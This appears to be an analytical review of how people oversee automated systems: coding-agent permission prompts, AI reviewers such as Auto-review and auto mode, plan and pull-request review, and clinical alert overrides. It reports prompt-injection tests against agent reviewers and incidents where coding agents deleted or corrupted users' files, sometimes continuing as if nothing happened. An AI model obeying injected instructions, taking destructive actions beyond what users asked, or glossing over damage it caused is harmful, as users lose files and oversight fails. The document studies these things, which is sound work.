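The 99.1% figure seems to have another weakness. Trębacz and colleagues say they measured acceptance against requests that users had approved. If the sample contained only such requests, the figure measures how often the reviewer approved what a user had approved. But they built Auto-review partly because tired users approve commands without understanding them. Agreement with those users shows that the reviewer won't annoy them, but it is much weaker evidence that the reviewer's decisions are correct.

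The safety tests used artificial cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that resulted from *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The second figure covers only three kinds of attack, and including the other kinds, such as destructive deletions, lowers it to 90.2%. OpenAI says the additional misses were mostly cases the reviewer judged not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. If that is fair, the catch rate depends heavily on who decides which cases belong in the test.

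OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 83% don't show which company's reviewer is better, because one set of cases was artificial and the other real. In the one direct comparison, Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against both products. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

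Most of that gap comes from the underlying models. With prompts and reviewers switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while Auto-review and the Codex sandbox together stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Dangerous actions still get past both reviewers, and both companies warn users not to treat them as a guarantee.

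### What people do when the agent doesn't ask

Even without approval prompts, a developer can watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports rates of auto-approval and interruption among people who joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

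Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data.

Someone who reached 750 sessions within five months of signing up averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning, so the rise may partly reflect which users stayed rather than users changing their minds with experience. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted.

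A developer who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a developer who auto-approves actions has to interrupt it. Some of the increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% may therefore be objections that would have been counted as refusals under manual approval.

People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user wanted to add missing technical context or correct Claude, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. None of the five most common reasons was stopping a dangerous action. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

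An interruption can prevent harm only if the user notices the problem in time. Interrupting works well when an agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong bug, but a deletion that takes a second will have removed the files before the user notices.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, so it sometimes asked for permission even when it didn't have to. Auto mode has probably made these requests rarer, because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them.

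The study also covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. People had some involvement in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It still makes sense that the longest and most complex jobs tend to get the least step-by-step review, because approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows.

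### Reports of damaged files

The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show some of what can go wrong with coding agents. They cover 13 agents between February 2024 and March 2026, and exclude cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. Somebody suffered confirmed harm in 158 of them. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

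Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42% the harm reached beyond the project folder. Of the cases where it was clear from the report whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. Most users noticed straight away, but in 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had happened.

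Zhong and colleagues judged that user review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Zhong and colleagues counted automatic approval as a cause in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. That share is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but this doesn't show that bypass mode is as safe as answering prompts. The figures come from different products and periods, and the 80 leave out any reports in which automatic approval was on but wasn't counted as a cause. People who run agents without prompts may also choose safer places to do it, as Anthropic advises. The reports do show that some people use automatic approval on machines holding files they can't replace.

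Stricter settings can backfire too. Delete protection got in the way when one Cursor user wanted the agent to clear up some duplicate files. The only option offered was to switch it off for all later actions as well. The user did so, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to the end. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them, so the agent can work without asking. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to reject them. The user makes one decision about the results instead of dozens about commands, and the results are easier to judge if the user reads the list of changes. Discarding changes can't undo an agent's reading of a password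 or other secret, so YoloFS still asks before it lets an agent open sensitive files.

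## Review of plans, code and pull requests written by agents

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to Anthropic. Developers also often object to finished work, and maintainers of public projects close about a fifth of agents' pull requests without merging them.

### Plans

An agent's plan describes the changes it intends to make before it makes any of them. Suppose a developer asks for a way to log in with a Google account, and the plan includes adding a library, removing the existing password login and updating twelve tests. A developer who wanted to keep passwords will see the mistake straight away. They could easily miss it in the commands that carry out the plan, because installing a library, editing a file and running tests all look reasonable on their own. The developer can judge the plan mainly by knowing what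 they want, without having to work out what each command will do to the machine.

Developers may reject a plan to ask for changes. If they rejected one draft for every draft they approved, the rejection rate would be 50%, yet every task could still end with an approved plan. A rate of 39% means about two rejected plans for every three approved ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many rejections led to a revised plan and how many ended the task.

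Logs from outside Anthropic give some support for the figure. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 18,000 coding-agent sessions that open-source developers chose to publish. Presenting a finished plan accounted for only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls (individual actions such as reading a file or running a command), but it was the last tool call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

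By a rough estimate from these numbers, users stopped the agent at 35% of its plans. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. If its users also wrote 69% of the 229,000 messages, they interrupted about 7,100 times, and about 1,050 of those interruptions came right after one of the 2,966 plans. The estimate could be far off if Claude Code sessions were longer or shorter than average, but it suggests that Anthropic's 39% isn't just a result of how Anthropic counted.

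Plans were also rare in these logs, at about one for every four Claude Code sessions. Developers can ask for a plan before the work starts, and those who do presumably mean to read it, whereas permission prompts appear whether or not the developer wants them.

### Corrections after the agent has finished

Baumann and colleagues studied sessions from 589 users between January and September 2026. The users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7% of turns.

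A language model measured pushback by reading each user message, along with the session up to that point, and labelling it as a correction ("you changed the wrong file"), a rejection ("undo that"), a report that something didn't work, or none of these. Two people labelled 90 messages separately and agreed 94% of the time on whether a message was pushback. The model matched the final human labels on 79 of 100 messages. The true pushback rate could be as low as about 25% if all the model's errors were false alarms, or as high as about 67% if they were all misses.

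The pushback label is also broad. It includes messages such as "actually, let's do X instead", even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked for.

Pushback differs from refusing permission mainly in its timing. The user objects after the agent has run its commands and edited the files, so an objection can get the work redone but can't stop a harmful command. Objecting also takes very little effort, because the user has to write the next message anyway. A developer can approve every command in a session and still push back after every turn.

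Baumann and colleagues could match the agents' code clearly to a commit, a saved set of changes in the project's history, in just under half of the logged sessions. In those sessions, 59.4% of the lines the agents wrote ended up in a commit. Users deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest, typically because the user had asked for something different.

The 59.4% probably overestimates how much agent code people keep, because the logs leave out sessions whose output the user abandoned completely. Some deleted code could have come back in another form, but 92 of 100 deletions checked were permanent. The figure was 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects also more than tripled.

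Users kept more of the agent's code when they wrote almost none themselves, and better code alone is unlikely to explain why. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, known as vibe coding, users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the person wrote some of the code too. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the mixed ones. The scanner counts trivial weaknesses along with serious ones, so this doesn't prove that vibe coders read less carefully.

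### What happens to a pull request

The changes in a pull request sit on a separate branch while automated checks build the software and run its tests. Reviewers can comment on individual lines and ask for revisions. A maintainer, who has the right to change the project, then merges the request, closes it or leaves it open.

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset from the code-hosting site GitHub. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, analysed 33,596 requests to fairly popular projects. Maintainers had merged 71.5% and closed 21.6% without merging, and 6.9% were still open. The requests date from the first seven months of 2025, so they describe agents much weaker than today's. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, give the results for each agent in the same data:

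| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |

Codex accounts for nearly two-thirds of the requests, so it dominates the overall rate. Without Codex, the merge rate drops to 51%.

Acceptance rates also depend on whether open pull requests are counted. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* excludes them, which raises Copilot's acceptance rate from 43% to 55%. With open requests excluded, maintainers accepted 85.8% of Codex's requests and 82.6% of those written by people, so a rejection rate of around one in six is normal for human work.

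Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of attempts to make software faster. Maintainers also merged large changes less often than small ones, and each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) followed Python projects until November 2025. Maintainers had merged 77% of the agents' closed pull requests, compared with about 85% of people's. The agents' rate was also 77% in the slightly earlier AIDev data, though the two studies cover different sets of projects.

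### Why maintainers close pull requests

Ehsani and colleagues examined a sample of 600 rejected pull requests and found that 38% had closed without any meaningful human response. Another 23% duplicated work in a different request, and 17% had failed the automated checks. Reviewers had called the code incorrect or incomplete in only about 6%.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) inspected 353 rejections, leaving out requests with no human comments. Even so, it found no visible reason for 33.1% of them. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7%. The remaining 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, such as somebody having already made the change another way.

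Maintainers had rejected 37% of the requests in the larger set that Peralta and colleagues sampled from. If these shares are typical of that set, maintainers rejected about 13% of all requests for a visible fault in the agent's work. Counting every unexplained rejection as a fault would raise this to 25%.

Most of the rejected pull requests in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* had no explanation for the rejection, whether they came from agents (69%) or people (62%). People had opened 2.9% of the agents' rejected requests only to see what the agent would do, and these were never meant to be accepted.

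### Who merges the agent's work

A merge can be just as hard to interpret, because the person who merges the code is often the person who asked for it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 agent pull requests meant to make software faster, all opened by October 2025. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from their user's own account. Among the requests that were merged, that same user merged 81% of Codex's, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's.

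Of 306 pull requests that users merged themselves, they merged 209 within an hour, and 97% of those have no comments. In one case, the owner of an audio project merged a Codex change after four minutes. The change was supposed to store the result of a calculation so that the program wouldn't repeat it, but the code never saved the result.

Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so a different account always has to merge them. This may explain part of the gap between Codex's 83% merge rate and Copilot's 43%. People who open pull requests from their own accounts can also discard poor attempts first.

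Peralta and colleagues found no sign of revisions after feedback, or of edits by reviewers, in 79.1% of 364 merged pull requests. In those cases, the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing to change. Another 5.5% had too little evidence to classify. Duma and colleagues found no record of a human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests in the wider AIDev data, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

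Human review has since become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for requests written by people. The typical time to merge an agent's request also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

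Whether this review is independent depends on the role of the person who started the agent. Averaged across projects and over the whole period, merged requests divide as follows:

| Who reviewed the request | Agents' requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

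Independent reviews covered 65.5% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48.0% of human ones, if the agent is treated as the author and the person who started it counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is treated as a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. The lower figure is more useful for judging oversight because the person who started the agent wants the change and may share its misunderstanding of the task, though they also know best what they asked for.

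Projects can review a larger share of agents' requests while giving each line less attention. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' requests, and their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. Approval of requests written by humans in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient with everyone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew, in data up to June 2026.

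### Does a good record earn approval?

Maintainers accept a larger share of pull requests from agents whose work they have accepted before. Among the performance-related pull requests that Qi and colleagues studied, projects merged 37% of those from agents new to the project and 31% of those from agents that had submitted before but had nothing merged. The share was 51% for agents with one to four earlier merges and 70% for agents with twenty or more.

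This pattern could arise because agents earn trust over time or because some projects are more permissive than others. A project that merges nearly everything soon reaches twenty merged requests, while a strict one may never do so. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and found no significant change in the merge rate from one quarter to the next. This suggests that lasting differences between projects explain much of the pattern.

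Qi and colleagues also tested 23 rejected changes whose descriptions included a measured improvement. Six achieved at least half of the claimed gain, four achieved less, and 13 showed no gain or made performance worse. In a separate test of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine had no significant effect or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

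The two success rates aren't comparable, because Qi and colleagues chose the two samples differently and judged them by different rules. Many of the rejections may have been right, but reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected pull requests, which means few reviewers can have known whether the speed-up was real.

Maintainers may still have noticed other aspects of quality. Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of changes without telling it which had been merged. Each pair had one merged and one rejected change from the same agent and project. The model chose the merged change in 33 pairs, often because it was easier to read or added less unnecessary code.

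### Why the rates differ so much

| Unit of review | What counts as a refusal | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user answers no | 3% |
| Plan | The user rejects it | 39% |
| Agent's turn | The user pushes back afterwards | 45.7% |
| Line of code | The user deletes it before the commit | 29.8% |
| Pull request | Somebody closes it without merging | 21.6% |

Only the prompt and plan figures come from the same product and user population. The rates also don't rise steadily with the size of the unit being reviewed. Users delete about 30% of lines of code, which are tiny units, while pull requests, the largest unit, are rejected less often than plans. By the time a pull request exists, somebody may already have corrected the agent several times and deleted the worst of its code.

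Much of the gap between rejection rates for prompts and plans could arise because a plan bundles many commands. If each command had an independent 3% chance of containing something the user would refuse, a bundle of 16 would have a 39% chance of containing at least one such command. The same user, reading everything with the same care, could therefore refuse 3% of commands and 39% of plans. This is only an illustration, because real faults tend to cluster and a plan is more than a list of commands. The rate of pushback also falls when it is measured over smaller units. The agents in Baumann and colleagues' logs made almost nine tool calls per user message, so users objected about once every 19 calls, or 5% of the time.

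The effort of refusing also affects how often people approve. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, because the agent hasn't written any code yet, and the user was going to stop and read at that point anyway. Refusing a command interrupts a task halfway through. A pull request that the maintainer ignores stays out of the project and may eventually close as a rejection, so inattention lowers the approval rate for pull requests, while it raises the rate for permission prompts.

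People also seem to take more care where they think mistakes would do more harm. Among projects that merged some agent work unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of changes to tests went through without a human review, compared with 25% of bug fixes. It makes sense to read plans more closely than commands, because a bad plan can waste an hour and most commands are harmless. But potential harm can't fully explain how carefully people review, because a single command can do more damage than any plan and developers still approve dangerous commands.

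There may also be more reason to reject plans than commands. A short request leaves many decisions to the agent, and the developer often first sees those decisions in the plan. Once the developer has agreed to a plan, most of the commands that follow should be acceptable. If so, a low rejection rate for commands would partly result from careful review of the plan.

To find out whether Claude Code users read commands less carefully than plans, researchers would have to plant the same error in both, such as deleting the wrong database, and show some developers the plan and others only the command.

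## Clinical alerts, recommendations and drafts

Hospitals have logged doctors' responses to alerts from prescribing software for more than twenty years, and researchers can use patients' records to judge whether a response was right and whether anyone was harmed. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules that people wrote, not from models that learned from data. Language models, which arrived much later, suggest diagnoses and draft replies to patients, and the clinician decides whether to use what they produce.

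### From order to override

A man who takes tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate may ask his doctor for sildenafil (Viagra), but together the two drugs can make blood pressure fall sharply. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied what happens to orders for interacting drugs like these in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals.

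When the doctor enters the order, the software checks sildenafil against the patient's other current medicines, using about 5,000 rules for pairs of drugs. The rules come from commercial databases. A committee approved them and has repeatedly adjusted them to reduce false alarms.

Each alert has one of three levels. Level 1 is for life-threatening combinations, and the doctor has to stop the interacting drug before continuing. Level 2 is for combinations likely to cause serious injury, and the doctor can either cancel the order or override the alert. Level 3 alerts appear on the screen without interrupting anyone.

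The sildenafil alert is at level 2. To override it, the doctor picks a reason, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination", from a short list, and the order goes ahead. A doctor who picks "other" should also type an explanation, but the box was empty in 80 of the 98 such cases that Slight and colleagues sampled.

### How widely the rates vary

Doctors in these practices overrode 60.2% of 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011. Doctors at a 326-bed hospital in Medina overrode 92% of drug interaction alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), which counted every such alert for inpatients in 2020. About one drug order in 13 set off an alert.

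Allergy alerts can be overridden even more often. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found an override rate of 98.9% at a university hospital in Alabama. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert that was overridden much less often at Sanford Health, a health system based in South Dakota. The alert appears when a doctor orders certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen, for a patient whose genes make the body clear them slowly.

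| Type of alert | Where and when | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | Alabama hospital, 2023 | 101,492 | 98.9% |
| Drug interaction | Medina hospital, 2020 | 7,098 | 92% |
| Drug interaction, screened rules | US primary care, 2009–2011 | 24,849 | 60.2% |
| Genes and painkillers | Sanford Health, 2020–2024 | 2,361 | 37% |

All four studies analyzed existing hospital logs, and none changed the alerts to see what doctors would do. The hospitals also set different thresholds for showing an alert, so the table can't be used to rank their doctors by how carefully they read alerts.

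The 37% override rate at Sanford varied widely by specialty. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of these alerts, orthopaedic doctors 31%, family and internal medicine doctors 52%, and rheumatologists 57%. Much of this variation seems to come from patients' prescription histories. Doctors overrode 4% of alerts when the patient had no earlier prescription for one of the painkillers, and 75% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old. Massmann and colleagues chose the 409-day cutoff because it separated overridden alerts from the rest well in the same data, so the contrast may be a little smaller elsewhere. Primary care doctors still had higher odds of overriding alerts after adjustment for history.

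"The patient already takes it" is not always a good reason to continue, though it is an understandable one. Taking high doses of these painkillers for a long time can cause stomach bleeding, so a few months without trouble doesn't rule it out.

The override rate also depends on a generous definition of acceptance. Massmann and colleagues counted an override only if the doctor kept one of the flagged painkillers at the same dose. Lowering the dose, switching to naproxen, ordering an opioid and ordering nothing all counted as accepting the alert. Some of the opioid orders were probably not responses to the alert, because they came from standard bundles of orders that already included an opioid.

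### How researchers judge an override

In the first of two steps in Slight and colleagues' study, a panel judged 496 overrides, mainly by looking up the danger of each drug pair in reference databases. It considered 338 (68.2%) appropriate. Of the 158 it considered inappropriate, 45 exposed the patient to a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 to serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger in the nervous system) and 26 to heart damage or a disturbed heart rhythm.

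A pharmacist then read the charts of the 338 patients whose doctors had appropriately overridden an alert, to see whether the doctors had followed through. A promise to monitor counted as kept only if the doctor ordered the right test in time, for example within two weeks for the heart drug digoxin. Doctors kept 43 of 121 such promises. Across all the reasons for overriding, the desired follow-up took place in 214 of the 338 cases, so 43% of the 496 overrides were both appropriate and properly followed up.

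Whether an override is judged appropriate depends heavily on the criteria. Poly and colleagues' review lists another study of outpatient alerts from the same three years, by several of the same researchers, with the same 60.2% override rate for drug interactions. Assessors in that study judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. The two studies probably used much the same alerts, so most of the gap between 68% and 12% must come from differences in how the alerts were sampled and judged. Close agreement between two assessors doesn't remove this problem, since both apply the same rules.

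The 496 overrides weren't typical either, because Slight and colleagues took eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Clinicians who override nearly every alert probably let dangerous orders through more often than their colleagues do, so the share of all overrides that were appropriate may well be higher than 68.2%.

Even a perfect assessment of overrides wouldn't show what share of bad orders doctors caught, because it leaves out the orders they cancelled. If the sampled share of inappropriate overrides held for all 14,966, about 4,770 orders went ahead that shouldn't have. Doctors cancelled about 9,880 orders. With the same 60.2% override rate, they caught 67% of the bad orders if every cancellation was right, but 51% if only half were.

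Doctors in Medina gave similar reasons in the log that Alanazi and colleagues studied, promising to monitor the patient in 33% of overrides and to adjust the dose in 27%. The researchers took this to mean that physicians were ready to deal with the consequences of most interactions, but they didn't review charts to see whether the doctors kept their promises. Their interpretation is too optimistic if these doctors followed through as rarely as the American doctors did.

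### Harm after an override

Poly and colleagues report one study of dose alerts in which 5.0 adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) followed every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 1.3 for every 100 appropriate overrides.

However, assessors judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate, and most of the harm followed these. Out of 1,000 overridden alerts, about 12 events would follow the 888 appropriate overrides and about 6 would follow the 112 inappropriate ones. If the inappropriate overrides had carried the same risk as the appropriate ones, there would have been about four fewer events, which matters in a hospital that shows tens of thousands of alerts a year.

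A second study, in intensive care, covered several kinds of alert and counted potential as well as definite harm. It found 16.5 such events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Patients whose doctors had overridden alerts inappropriately also stayed in intensive care about two days longer. Severity of illness could explain some of these differences, because sicker patients stay longer, receive more drugs, set off more alerts and have more time to come to harm. The study also compared overrides only with other overrides, so it doesn't show how much harm doctors prevented by heeding alerts.

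### What a 90% override rate can mean

People sometimes override an alert because the alert is bad. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent one asks staff to verify the medicines that a newly admitted patient was taking at home. Pharmacists and physicians share that job, and the alert appears when a physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished, so even a physician who read it carefully would override it. Users overrode it 99% of the time.

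An alert can also stop making sense when hospital practices change. Another Mayo alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides rose steeply in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19, although nobody had changed the alert.

In other cases the alert is reasonable, but the doctor has information that the rule doesn't use. At the Alabama hospital, 70% of allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had already received there, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Only 9.7% of alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. A doctor who knows that the patient took the same drug last month and was fine has good reason to override the alert.

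But inattention is also likely at that hospital, because the override rate barely changed with the circumstances. It was 98.9% for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% for drugs with no such record, and 98.9% for mild reactions and 98.5% for potentially life-threatening ones such as anaphylaxis. Doctors who weighed each alert would probably have been at least a little more cautious about anaphylaxis than about nausea, although nearly all the alerts in each group may have been wrong. Physicians also told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect the alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them.

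At Sanford, by contrast, the override rate ranged from 4% to 75% depending on the patient's history, so doctors must have been taking some notice of the patient. Comparing override rates between groups of patients is therefore more useful than looking at the overall rate, and any hospital can do it with its existing logs.

Making an override laborious is another way to separate carelessness from disagreement. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wants to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs has to contact a pharmacist for a password that changes daily. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) found that doctors went ahead in 111 of 170 cases, or 65.3%. They can hardly have missed the alert. The patients' records showed no harm from the interactions, though with only 111 cases the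 true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%.

Nasuhara and colleagues reduced the 1,449 alerts in Hokkaido's system log to 170 by merging repeats for the same doctor, patient and pair of drugs. Some repeats came from doctors new to the system who clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert and accidentally cancelled their own order, so in the raw log they look as if they heeded the warning.

### Removing alerts and sorting them by severity

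Removing irrelevant alerts lowers the override rate even if doctors behave exactly as before. If a doctor receives 1,000 alerts, 900 of them irrelevant, and overrides all 900 plus 30 of the 100 relevant ones, the override rate is 93%. Removing 600 of the irrelevant alerts lowers the rate to 82.5%. The doctor has 600 fewer interruptions but still lets the same 30 dangerous orders through.

The Harvard-affiliated practices had trimmed their rules and sorted them into levels. Slight and colleagues contrast their 60% with an earlier study in which physicians overrode 89.4% of high-severity interaction alerts, under a system that set the threshold for alerting too low. The rate was lower in the trimmed system, as one would hope, but the doctors, software and years also differed. Trimming didn't solve the problem, since the 158 inappropriate overrides came from the trimmed system.

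Sanford comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. In April 2023 it stopped showing the painkiller alert in surgical areas, where the orders are active only briefly. Across the whole health system, doctors overrode 34% of these alerts in 2022, 38% in 2023 and 40% in 2024. Differences of this size could be due to chance or a side effect of the change. General surgeons overrode 17% of the alerts, one of the lower rates, and removing alerts that people mostly heed raises the average. A hospital that judged the change by its override rate might wrongly conclude that the change had failed.

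Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts, assuming that patients who had received a drug before had tolerated it. The software can identify these alerts from the administration records it already holds. The assumption needs checking before the hospital suppresses any alerts, because the record of a dose doesn't by itself show that the patient had no reaction.

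Some useless alerts are hard to remove. Four of the eight Mayo alerts that consistently produced the most overrides exist mainly to meet regulatory requirements.

### An alert that proposes a treatment

The blood-pressure alert that Samal and colleagues studied is still a fixed rule, but it proposes orders. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and put off another 14.6% by clicking "remind me next visit". That button was the only way to decline without giving a reason, and some doctors clicked it visit after visit.

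Timing was part of the problem, because the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, often before the two had spoken. One doctor wrote that they had not yet met the patient.

The alert's low acceptance rate didn't capture most of its influence. The study was part of a randomised trial, in which doctors who saw the alert took an action in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% among doctors who never saw it. Many of those who saw it must have dismissed it, talked to the patient and then ordered the treatment in the usual way.

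In four of the acceptances, however, a doctor apparently signed for a drug by mistake. One patient wrote that their medicine list included losartan, which they had never taken. The doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug.

### Drafted replies to patients

American patients send their doctors many messages through online portals, and several health systems now use a language model to draft the replies. The clinician sees the draft beneath the patient's message and can start from it or from an empty reply, so they can ignore the draft without explicitly rejecting it.

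Clinicians mostly ignore the responses that AI drafts for them. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, gathered 23 studies, a few of them from live use with GPT-4. In one, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, they used 20% on average. In a third, the share rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but the first figure came from 27 physicians and the second from a group that also included 17 nurses. Nurses in the 12% study were keener on the tool than physicians were, so the increase may be due more to the added nurses than to anyone changing their mind.

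Clinicians seldom used a draft without editing it. In the study with the rising figures, they sent 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, likewise describes a near-universal need for edits before sending.

The edits matter because some drafts are dangerous. Hu and colleagues reviewed a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The live studies didn't plant such drafts, so they can't show how many a busy clinician would catch.

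Checking drafts also uses up the time they were meant to save. One of the live studies found no change in how long replies took, and another found that clinicians spent longer reading and sent longer answers. Clinicians in the first study did report less exhaustion, so they may value a starting point even when it saves no time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research that compared AI replies with real ones and analyzed 146,000 portal conversations. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than they would spend writing the reply themselves.

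Most of the figures from live use come from models that are several generations old, so clinicians may well use a larger share of drafts today.

Drafted X-ray reports are accepted much more often. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-rays in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of those by radiologists. Since readers also rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports, we can't infer much about the AI from its 30% rejection rate. The readers were also rating reports for a study, where accepting one had no consequences for a patient.

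### Experiments with planted errors

Planting errors in the suggestions is a much better way to measure whether clinicians check what they accept. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

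| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in about 80% of the cases with a planted error. Some of these ratings may not have copied the suggestion, since the scale has several categories. But if most did, these radiologists followed wrong suggestions about as often as right ones, and their reading of the image had almost no effect on their ratings. The very experienced group clearly used the image, but still gave a wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a planted error.

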